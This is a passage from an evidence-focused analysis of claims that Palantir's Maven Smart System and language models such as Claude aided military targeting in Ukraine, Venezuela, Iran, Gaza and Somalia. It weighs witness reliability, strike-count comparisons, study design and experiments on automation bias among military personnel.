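American officials had a reason to play this down. They used the phrase "points of interest" instead of "target" because the legal meaning of "target" might have made the United States a party to the war. Palantir's executives had the opposite incentive. In February 2024, Time magazine reported Karp's remark that the company's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". The following month, *Ukraine's Secret Weapon* (Grylls, 2024), an article in The Times of London, described gunners at the front "getting orders from Palantir software". The article drew on Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive vice-president, who recalled that President Zelensky had invited the company's executives to his bunker in 2022.

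Mosley's visits make it credible that Ukrainian forces use the software in targeting, so claim 3 is well supported. Verifying Karp's "most" would require a count of all the targets Ukraine attacks, including those a drone crew finds and hits by itself, and neither Ukraine nor Palantir has published one. "Responsible for" is also unclear, since it could mean that the software displayed the target, found it, or made the strike possible.

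### The capture of Maduro

American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas in January 2026. Kraus writes that Maven's software reportedly supported the operation, while Airwars refers to revelations that the military used Claude. Both may refer to the same report, since Claude had reached the classified networks through Palantir's platform, but a commander could also use the rest of MSS without using a language model.

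The reports relied on unnamed people, and Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing over the company's restrictions, and the news that Claude had been used in a raid increased the tension. People on either side of the dispute could have had a motive to talk, though that doesn't make the reports false. An official might have wanted to show that the restrictions were unrealistic, and someone at a technology company might have disliked the work.

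Neither Kraus nor Airwars specifies what the software did. Claude might have summarised intercepted messages, compared plans or translated a document. The evidence comes from unnamed sources and supports claim 3, but no higher claim. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, later wrote that AI tools had enabled "such a seamless military success as the Maduro kidnapping", but gave no source for the causal claim.

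### The campaign against Iran

For Iran, by contrast, officials spoke on the record and at once. On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in a video briefing that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He did not name a product. Cameron Stanley named MSS the next day, when he demonstrated it at Palantir's AIPCon conference. Both were well placed to know, since Cooper commanded the forces concerned and Stanley ran the Pentagon office responsible for the software.

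The speakers also had something to promote. Feinberg's memo had put MSS under Stanley's office three days earlier, and most of the audience were Palantir's customers and staff. But Stanley is not the only source for the claim that CENTCOM used MSS. Klare cites senior officials for it, and Manson had reported it separately for Bloomberg. Manson was more careful than the speakers about how important MSS was. She told Democracy Now! that the number of targets on the first day, a thousand, was "not exclusively down to AI", and she told Carnegie that the language models were speeding up the steps that led to a decision, not finding targets in imagery.

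According to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg television interview, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicts that people will remember the first large combat operation that was "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI.

In the same interview, as broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that in this war one person planned twice as many in two weeks.

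Those figures imply that each target now takes 1,300 to 2,600 times less labour than in 2003. Sankar said the software made American service members 50 times more productive "than the adversary", but offered no numbers to support the comparison. When he compared old and new planning for CBS in October, his figures were two weeks for the old way and four hours for the new, down from six months and two weeks. He may have been describing different tasks each time. Nobody can check any of the ratios without knowing which tasks he meant, and they are best read as a sales pitch about a real and probably large saving.

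His more important claim, in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, was that American forces had "accomplished more than twice as much per day of strikes" as they could have in earlier conflicts of this size. He attributed this to the technology together with the people using it. This amounts to claim 6 applied to the campaign's pace, that there would have been fewer strikes each day without the software. Palantir has an interest in making this claim, but its critics make it too. If it is true, the software also added whatever errors came with the extra strikes, unless it made each strike safer by enough to compensate.

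In the same interview, Fox asked Sankar about the Iranian girls' school. He largely deferred to the Pentagon's investigation, then speculated that it would show that more sophisticated technology prevents such harm. To support this, he said that only 6 percent of bombs hit their targets in the Second World War and that the bombardment before the Normandy landings killed 50,000 French civilians. Bombing has become more accurate since 1944, but much of the improvement came from guided weapons, which were in wide use long before MSS.

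For Iran as a whole, claim 3 is about as certain as anything in this field can be without documents. The officials' statements make it reasonable to presume claim 4 for many of the targets, but they do not identify any of those targets. The support for claim 6 concerns the speed of the campaign and comes mostly from people who sell or run the software, but nobody has published an estimate of what CENTCOM would have done without it.

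### Gaza

The accusations about Gaza are the most serious Palantir faces, and they often treat several different systems as one. The January 2024 partnership is well established, and a Palantir executive said it supports "war-related missions".

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, took this further in a 2025 report to the Human Rights Council on companies that do business with Israel. She found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir had supplied predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and deploying military software, and its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which can combine battlefield data for automated decisions. She treated the partnership and a remark by Karp as signs that the company's leaders knew of unlawful uses of force and did not withdraw. Special rapporteurs cannot compel a company or an army to hand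 over records, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Israel rejects her work as biased, and the United States imposed sanctions on her in July 2025. Her findings about Palantir support claim 1, give some support to claim 2, and address part of claim 7, but they do not trace the software to a strike.

Washington Free Beacon's *Karp's Quest to Save the Shire* recounts how a protester at a conference in April 2025 shouted that Palantir's AI technology kills Palestinians, and Karp, the company's chief executive, answered, "Mostly terrorists, that's true." Taken literally, he accepted that Palantir's technology plays a part in killing Palestinians. But the answer, which the audience applauded, may instead have been a retort about who was dying in the war. Karp would not normally know whom an Israeli unit had killed or which program had proposed the target.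 Still, he could easily have said that Palantir's software was not used that way, and he did not.

Much of the public argument concerns two other systems. Gospel produces lists of buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, drawing on accounts from Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military had developed Lavender itself, through its intelligence unit 8200. Airwars repeats the best-known details, that Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each person he reviewed and described his role as "a stamp of approval". The officers described their own service's conduct at some risk and with nothing obvious to gain, which makes their account unusually strong. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as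 terrorists, and neither its denial nor the officers' account is about Palantir.

Palantir's denial of any link to these two systems fits what is known about who built them. The company also says it is proud to support Israeli defence in other programmes. Its denial does not address how Israeli units use Palantir's own software, for instance whether staff plan strikes with it on targets that came from elsewhere, but this omission is not evidence that they do.

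Michael Steinberger's biography of Karp, *The Philosopher in the Valley* (2025), contains the most specific claims about Israeli operations. He writes that Israeli forces used Palantir's technology in the 2024 campaign in Lebanon that killed much of Hezbollah's leadership, and in the operation that blew up the group's pagers. Steinberger had long access to Karp, so he could learn things other reporters could not, but his informants had a reason to want Palantir linked with two operations that its admirers regard as triumphs. Both operations were aimed at Lebanon. His account makes it more likely that Israeli forces also used the software in Gaza, but it doesn't show how.

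Some critics ignore these gaps. Ethics Unwrapped says that Israel has killed many civilians "with Maven Project AI tools", but gives no source, and Maven is an American programme. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, says that Palantir has supplied the Israeli government since 2013 and accuses it of complicity in genocide. A contract could confirm the supply, but complicity depends on what the software did and what the company knew. The public record contains no log, order or named witness account showing that Palantir's software was used in a particular strike in Gaza. Given the company's own statements about its missions, claim 3 is a fair inference for the war as a whole, but claim 4 has no public support for any strike.

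### Weighing the witnesses

Officials who speak on the record are the best source for whether a command had the software and used it, because they know, their names are attached, and colleagues would notice a falsehood. They are much less reliable on the details of a strike that went wrong. After the Barisha raid, an American defence official said that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on helicopters. An internal 2020 email obtained by NPR acknowledged that nobody had fired from the van.

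Executives know what their product can do, but they are often poorly placed to know what a customer did with it. The 2013 Wall Street Journal column that Palantir put on its website defended the company by saying that government employees use the software and Palantir's engineers do not see the data. If that is so, Karp could not have counted Ukraine's targets. Engineers who work beside soldiers, as Palantir's did in the Army's exercises, do see some of the data, but then the company also knows more about the failures. Either way, the company should know as much about bad outcomes as good ones, yet its executives speak freely about the pace of the Iranian campaign and defer to investigators about the school.

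A company may have innocent reasons for not discussing an incident. It may have promised its customer to keep quiet, and its lawyers will advise it to. But investors reward stories of success in war, and executives can profit as a result. Karp's pay was $6.8 billion in 2024, when Palantir's shares rose more than any others in the S&P 500, according to the New Statesman (2025), which also quotes his 2022 remark that "Bad times are incredibly good for Palantir". An executive's claim of credit therefore needs support from someone who would not profit from it, while an admission of failure would need almost no other support.

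Manson interviewed hundreds of people for the book, and most of its detail comes from unnamed insiders. Kraus admires the book but suggests that readers may wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. In several of the book's anecdotes, the software detects something that people missed or were slower to see. In Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had overlooked. An analyst took 40 seconds to see a shepherd walking into the path of a planned strike, and Maven took less than one second when later tested on the same video. At Barisha, Maven detected the van. All three accounts may be true, but a programme's veterans would naturally remember them better than the times when the model detected nothing useful. Stanley made a more general claim about human screeners at Palantir's conference, where he said of soldiers watching drone video,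 according to Pirate Wires, that "they get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted".

The same people also told Manson that the software had labelled clouds as school buses and mistaken trees for people, and that its early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. These admissions are more valuable than the accounts of success because nobody on the team gained by them. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, in a strike in which Maven had no part. A member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have been alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. The writer could not know that, and it is equally unfounded to blame the software for every strike at which it was present.

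Leaked and court-released documents are useful because they were not made for the public. In the internal video from August 2015 that Alden obtained, Karp told employees that the CIA was "recalcitrant" and might not like the company, at a time when outsiders thought of the agency as Palantir's great patron. Karp was still addressing an audience, since he was trying to keep up his staff's morale, and he predicted that the agency would have no choice once the whole world used Palantir. But the video does show that Palantir's reputation among spies was worse than its public image, which is another reason to doubt the bin Laden story.

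A document of this kind covers only what its author set out to examine. The analyst who wrote the summary in the Barisha file recommended a short top-secret annex with any evidence that the men in the van were combatants. That annex might also have recorded how the van was first noticed. In March 2023 CENTCOM told NPR that it could find no record that the annex was written.

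## Comparisons across many strikes

Outsiders rarely learn what the software did in any one strike, but they can compare civilian harm across many strikes before and after it was introduced. This requires a list of strikes, the date the software arrived and a count of the dead, but it doesn't require anyone to release logs. Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, tried this with The Intercept in November 2026. The war on Iran has since produced a much larger set of figures, mostly about speed, which both Palantir's admirers and its critics use.

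### Somalia before and after the first algorithms

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. According to Manson's book, Project Maven's first vision models arrived that month at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special forces. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

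Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays Airwars counts of 64 alleged American strikes in the earlier period and 153 in the later one. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven before the models arrived to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. The earlier strikes killed at least 0.39 civilians each on average, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

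Shabibi concluded that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article also names other causes for the rise in deaths and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI from a large sample, because the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used it. The headline could be read as making the stronger claim that AI caused the rise, which the figures cannot support.

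### What else changed in Somalia

The largest problem is that the rules changed at almost the same time. Shortly before the models arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes, and more dangerous ones, without any AI. The designation also came during the "before" period, so that period includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

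Later years suggest that the number of strikes depends heavily on policy and is not set by the software. The United States declared only 13 strikes in Somalia in 2022, when Maven's models were almost certainly much better than in 2017. In 2025, after Trump had again lifted restrictions, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) carried out 124, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined (DeCamp, 2026, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*).

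December 2017 is also when the models arrived, not when anyone began relying on them. Kraus recounts that the special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later came to accept it and found that it sometimes helped them detect people and vehicles. The AI was therefore switched off for an unknown part of the "after" period, and strikes from those weeks should be counted in the "before" period.

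None of this software was MSS. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing MSS for targeting in 2020, after the study period ended. Even without its flaws, the Somalia study would be about early vision models made by companies other than Palantir.

Counts of civilian harm are also unreliable. AFRICOM announced that a strike near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). In the first half of 2019, AFRICOM was internally tracking reports that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but at the time it acknowledged none for that year (The Intercept, 2020). By mid-2020 it had conceded four civilian deaths in at least 228 strikes, a total compiled by The War Horse. Official figures therefore can't be relied on alone, and Airwars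 is right to use Somali news, photographs and social media as well. But its count of harm would change with how many Somalis post about a strike or how many reporters can reach the site, even if the strikes stayed the same.

Airwars also counts strikes that the United States has never acknowledged. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) found that this distorted the figures for 2023, when the Airwars total rose from 20 to 47 while declared strikes rose only from 13 to 15. Many of the undeclared strikes were probably Turkish or Somali. New America warned against using the totals to compare different periods of the same war. The warning applies less to 2015–2019, because 2023 was the first year in more than a decade in which alleged strikes outnumbered declared ones.

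The difference between the two periods could also be due to chance. The published proportions imply about 9 strikes with reported casualties in the first period and 31 or a few more in the second. If the true risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap this wide between the proportions roughly one time in four or five. Death counts are even less stable, because a few strikes account for so many of the deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports the Pentagon's own total for two attacks in Yemen in 2025, which averages more than 70 deaths each. One strike like that in Somalia before December 2017 would have reversed the study's result.

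The study is equally weak as evidence that the models did no good. If the looser rules raised the share of harmful strikes by 80 percent and the AI then cut that share by 20 percent, the net rise would be 44 percent, which is about what Airwars found. It is still fair to put the burden of proof on the people who sell and run these systems. They have said for years that the systems protect civilians, but the public record from the first country where the Pentagon tried them out does not show it.

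### A design that would do better

Maven's uneven spread allows a better comparison. In 2018 it reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and many of the intended users held back from using it. A researcher with access could compare units that had the software with units in the same war, under the same rules, that did not have it yet. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of strikes that harm civilians falls from 20 to 15 percent in a unit that gets the software, and from 20 to 18 percent over the same months in a unit still waiting for it. The researcher would attribute two of the five points to something else, perhaps new rules or an easier enemy, and the other three to the software. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

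Comparing a unit that has the software with one still waiting for it works only if the two would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption fails if the Pentagon gave the software first to the busiest units, or if the most eager commanders asked for it. Choosing the order of delivery by lottery would solve the problem, and would take little extra effort because the Pentagon cannot equip every unit at once.

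To compare strikes made with and without the software, a researcher would need to know which unit carried out each strike, whether the software was on and anybody used it, what kind of target it was, which rules applied and who lived nearby. People who did not know which strikes had used AI would have to count the harm. The data would also need to include targets that staff considered and rejected, because a system that protects civilians does so partly by preventing strikes, and monitors on the ground cannot record strikes that never happen. Little of this information is public, and some of it may not exist. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and CENTCOM told Airwars that it could not match a particular deadly strike to its list of AI-assisted strikes.

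A study would also need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without to reliably detect a fall from 20 to 15 percent by the usual statistical standards. Somalia had 217 strikes in four years. The war on Iran had far more than enough, but according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary on the site Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven was behind almost all of the American strikes, which leaves very few to compare them with. Differences within MSS might still allow a comparison. Because the Marines decided in March 2026 not to use Claude in MSS, some staffs may have fought the later weeks of the war without a language model while others had one.

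The Pentagon could also test the models on a random sample of old strike videos, including those where nothing went wrong, without waiting for another war. This would show how often the models detect a civilian whom people missed and how often they raise a false alarm. The test in which Maven spotted a shepherd faster than an analyst proves little because it used one chosen video.

### The pace of the war on Iran

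CENTCOM and the White House published running totals of targets struck during the war on Iran. The table takes CENTCOM's counts from its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026) and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days*, and the White House total from Klare. The daily rates are each total divided by the number of days, and they are rough because every total is a lower limit.

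| Time since the war began | Targets struck so far | Targets a day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | more than 1,700 | 350 |
| 10 days | more than 5,000 | 470 |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | 320 |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 220 |

The rates fit the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which Pigman (2026) reported in April in *AI at war*. The first day was not typical, as the pace fell by about two thirds immediately afterward and was even lower by the end.

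Use of MSS, by contrast, rose during the campaign by 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones, month to month, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. If the software's output had limited the number of strikes, more use should have brought more strikes. A better explanation is that the first day's strikes drew on targets that analysts had prepared over years, and that aircraft, munitions and the shrinking list of worthwhile targets limited the pace afterwards. CENTCOM's fact sheet lists more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, about one for every target. Many of those flights will have carried no bombs, and ships and ground launchers fired some of the weapons, but hitting many more targets would have required many more flights.

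Officials nevertheless credit the software with all of the strikes. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that MSS and a companion data platform had "enabled" American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. "Enabled" could mean that staff used the software somewhere in the process, or that the strikes could not have happened without it.

Credit for one early strike count has shifted between accounts. According to Israel National News, Admiral Cooper said that his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours, a figure for the whole operation. In a sworn court declaration, Stanley attributed almost the same figure to MSS. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* then gave part of the credit to xAI's model, apparently because Stanley's declaration also praised it. But those strikes came in the first four days of the war,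 when Claude was the only language model in MSS, as far as the public record shows.

### The claim of a tenfold gain

CSIS's explainer on MSS describes the first day's total as ten times what American forces could have struck before they had the software, which implies an old limit of about 100 targets a day. The American record in Iraq contradicts this. On 21 March 2003, 14 years before Maven began, coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties as the main air campaign opened, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003), and General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that forces would hit several hundred targets in the coming hours.

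Cooper and Palantir's chief technology officer have the most reason to boast, but they claim much less. Cooper called the first 24 hours in Iran "nearly double the scale", evidently of an earlier American campaign, and the technology officer spoke of more than twice as many strikes a day. Both statements are consistent with several hundred targets in 2003.

CSIS may have taken the figure from a claim of a tenfold gain in targeting speed from computer vision, which the same explainer mentions in a passage on what an unnamed official told Manson. A staff that finds targets ten times faster does not strike ten times as many, because people still have to vet the targets and aircraft still have to fly to them.

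Even the doubling was due in good part to other factors. According to CENTCOM, the operation involved the largest concentration of American firepower in the region in a generation, and the command used cheap one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. Cooper listed more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighter aircraft, two aircraft carriers and bombers. Israel was striking Iran at the same time, which must have made the American pilots' work easier. American weapons have also become more accurate since 2003, so fewer aircraft have to return to the same target.

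It isn't clear that the two wars counted targets the same way. Just over 2,000 munitions for nearly 2,000 targets is about one weapon each, so a "target" in these totals was probably a single building, launcher or vehicle and rarely a whole base. If planners in 2003 counted a base as one target, the increase since then is smaller than it looks. Reporters and analysts also use the units interchangeably. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) panel, for example, described the White House's 13,000 targets as 13,000 strikes "conducted with AI assistance".

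Some of the difference remains after all these deductions. Airwars, which has no reason to exaggerate the Pentagon's performance, found that the campaign in Iran began with attacks on far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. Staffs kept up several hundred targets a day for five weeks, and software that replaced eight or nine separate systems very likely helped. How much it helped is unknown. A plausible guess is that it accounts for part of a doubling, and that it helped more in the later weeks, when staffs had to find and prepare new targets, than on the first day.

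### Speed and civilian harm

Critics of the speed of targeting argue that officers with less time for each target will notice fewer mistakes, and that approving more targets will lead to more mistakes. Craig Jones, who studies the kill chain, believes the process has become "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", according to the website Vision of Humanity. The site also cites a count by the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, about 15 percent of them children.

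That death toll is not yet evidence of AI's effect. It appears to cover the whole war, including Israeli strikes, and the school in Minab alone accounts for more than a hundred of the deaths. Dividing it by the 13,000 American targets gives 0.13 deaths per target, a third or less of the rate that Airwars found in Somalia before the models were introduced. The lower rate in the war with the most AI is not good evidence that AI made strikes safer, because a missile battery in the desert and a group of suspected militants in a village are different kinds of target, and the counts come from different groups using different methods.

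Defenders of the software argue that better information protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". On the day the Somalia study came out, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new emphasis on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. People inside the programme seem to believe the argument sincerely. One member of the Maven team, who saw American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson, "An algorithm would never have taken that shot". A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say it will save lives and "don't really specify how".

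Palantir's defenders have fewer numbers than its critics. Supporters told International Business Times (*Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*) that the system reduces collateral damage, but the figure Palantir's executives offered was the number of strikes, which doesn't measure accuracy. Deterrence and a shorter war would be real benefits, but a list of strikes couldn't show them. The critics' best measurements are also poor. Manson reports that the first Maven models' accuracy fell below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent, but those models date from 2017.

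The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, the harm per strike and the total harm. To keep the daily toll constant, a staff that strikes twice as many targets has to halve the harm per strike, and one that strikes ten times as many has to cut it by 90 percent. None of the people who advertise a tenfold gain in speed has published a figure close to that reduction. Like the invented campaign, this calculation assumes that extra speed leads to more strikes overall, not just the same number in less time.

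Comparing harm in Iran with harm in earlier wars would have the same problem that undermined the Somalia study. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, described the American approach as "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". If harm per strike rose, a change in leaders' attitudes could explain it as well as the software could.

Official counts will be slow to appear. The Pentagon's acceptance of the Yemen deaths became public in August 2026, more than a year after the strikes, and a similar delay would put the figures for Iran in 2027. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. A repeat of the Somalia study would therefore have less data. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public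 account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would also produce much of the missing evidence.

### Which claims a comparison can reach

Comparing strikes across a campaign can support claim 6, that there would have been fewer strikes or less harm without the software. If the software were introduced in stages and good records were kept, the comparison could also estimate the size of the difference. The existing figures fall well short of this. In Somalia, they establish claim 2 from December 2017 and claim 3 for an unknown part of that time, but they do not show whether the software increased or reduced harm. In Iran, they make it likely that the software increased the number of strikes a day, which is part of claim 6, but they do not show by how much. They also do not show whether the risk to civilians per target struck rose or fell.

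For a single strike, a comparison can give at most a starting probability. If Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran, then it very probably handled any particular one, which is claim 4. A comparison cannot establish claim 5, because a total does not show what one officer saw. It cannot establish claim 6 either. Even if AI had caused the entire increase in the share of harmful strikes in Somalia, about seven in ten of the harmful strikes after 2017 would have been harmful anyway, and a family could not learn from the counts whether the strike that harmed them was one of these.

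Testing Claim 7 requires a comparison that separates the suppliers' contributions, such as two vision models on the same display or two displays using the same database. The Pentagon's change of language models in 2026 came close to such an experiment, but the officials in charge have so far reported only which model users preferred.

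## Experiments on people who use machine advice

Experiments can test claim 5, that the software's output shaped a decision, more directly than strike counts can. An experimenter can choose the advice, know whether it is right, and record what people think before and after they see it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss something because the machine gave no alert (an omission error). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine does better. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the automated identification of aircraft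 and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The nine-country benchmark

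In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten harder ones in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of the harder rounds, they then saw an opinion attributed to an AI or a human analyst on their team. The opinion was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

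People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. The evidence for the most knowledgeable group is limited, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study mainly measured whether people changed their answers, for better or worse, so it doesn't show how often advice misled them.

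### Cadets, trainees and serving soldiers

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. These appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates are about 8 and 18 percent.

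Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is doubtful because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number of easier rounds in which 236 people would have received any AI advice. The count of rejections therefore seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so there would have been many such rounds. The experiment is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

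The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had no firm judgement of their own when they received bad advice. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI. But the cadets took part three years later, when people had seen much more of AI, and they were volunteers earning a tiny course bonus. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

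An Australian experiment found even less influence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner with a remote weapon. Each watched 12 short videos and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. Some videos had labels like those computer vision produces, and some of the labels were false. Neither correct nor false labels made a statistically significant difference.

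In one series of videos, the trainees made far more mistakes when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, so their more common error was shooting someone unarmed. Correct labels did not significantly reduce this error. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored all of them. With 81 participants, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

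The experiment closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It used a detailed replica of a targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. The participants approved strikes more readily on information from a human intelligence officer than from the software, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. Shereshevsky (2026), in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that more detailed information closed the gap and that the team found no automation bias. The essay does not give the size of the gap.

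This is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, which Shereshevsky says legal scholars often repeat without testing. But people who prefer human advice may still fail to spot bad advice from a machine. For example, if officers approved 95 percent of proposals from colleagues and 85 percent of those from software (these figures are invented), they would be averse to the software but still approve most of what it proposed, quite possibly including most of its mistakes.

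### What makes people accept or reject advice

Time pressure generally increases reliance on machines. In the nine-country survey, the harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. The Vincennes case shows that stress can also lead people to reject a correct reading.

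Some people respond more than others to a claim that an adviser is reliable. In the nine-country survey, people were only about 1.7 points more likely to switch when the AI was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" than when it was described as still in testing. The cadets switched nearly twice as often after the stronger description, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random under either description, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting the description. A confidence score in a targeting system helps only if it is accurate for the kind of target the officer is looking at.

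People can also become careless when a system really is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If computer vision has improved since the Pentagon's 2024 figures, staff may now be less prepared for its remaining mistakes.

Explanations are a popular remedy, and in the Israeli study more information made people as willing to act on the software's advice as on a human's. That is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, but did not improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when the model was wrong, showing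 people its evidence, reasoning and judgement more than halved their odds of reaching the right answer. Showing only its judgement had no statistically significant effect.

The experiments with language models used civilian tasks, and most suggest that people judge the models' advice poorly. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that a language model's written analysis did not significantly change how well people relied on an AI's predictions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 difficult questions with suggestions from a model. They adopted the suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

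One reason may be that people judge advice by its appearance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that answered questions with AI help tended to trust explanations containing quotations, although the coherence of the reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right. Skill at the task did not make people good at using advice either. At least one strong team ignored good advice too often, while a weak one accepted too much bad advice. Training in identifying targets might therefore make an officer more likely to reject a machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

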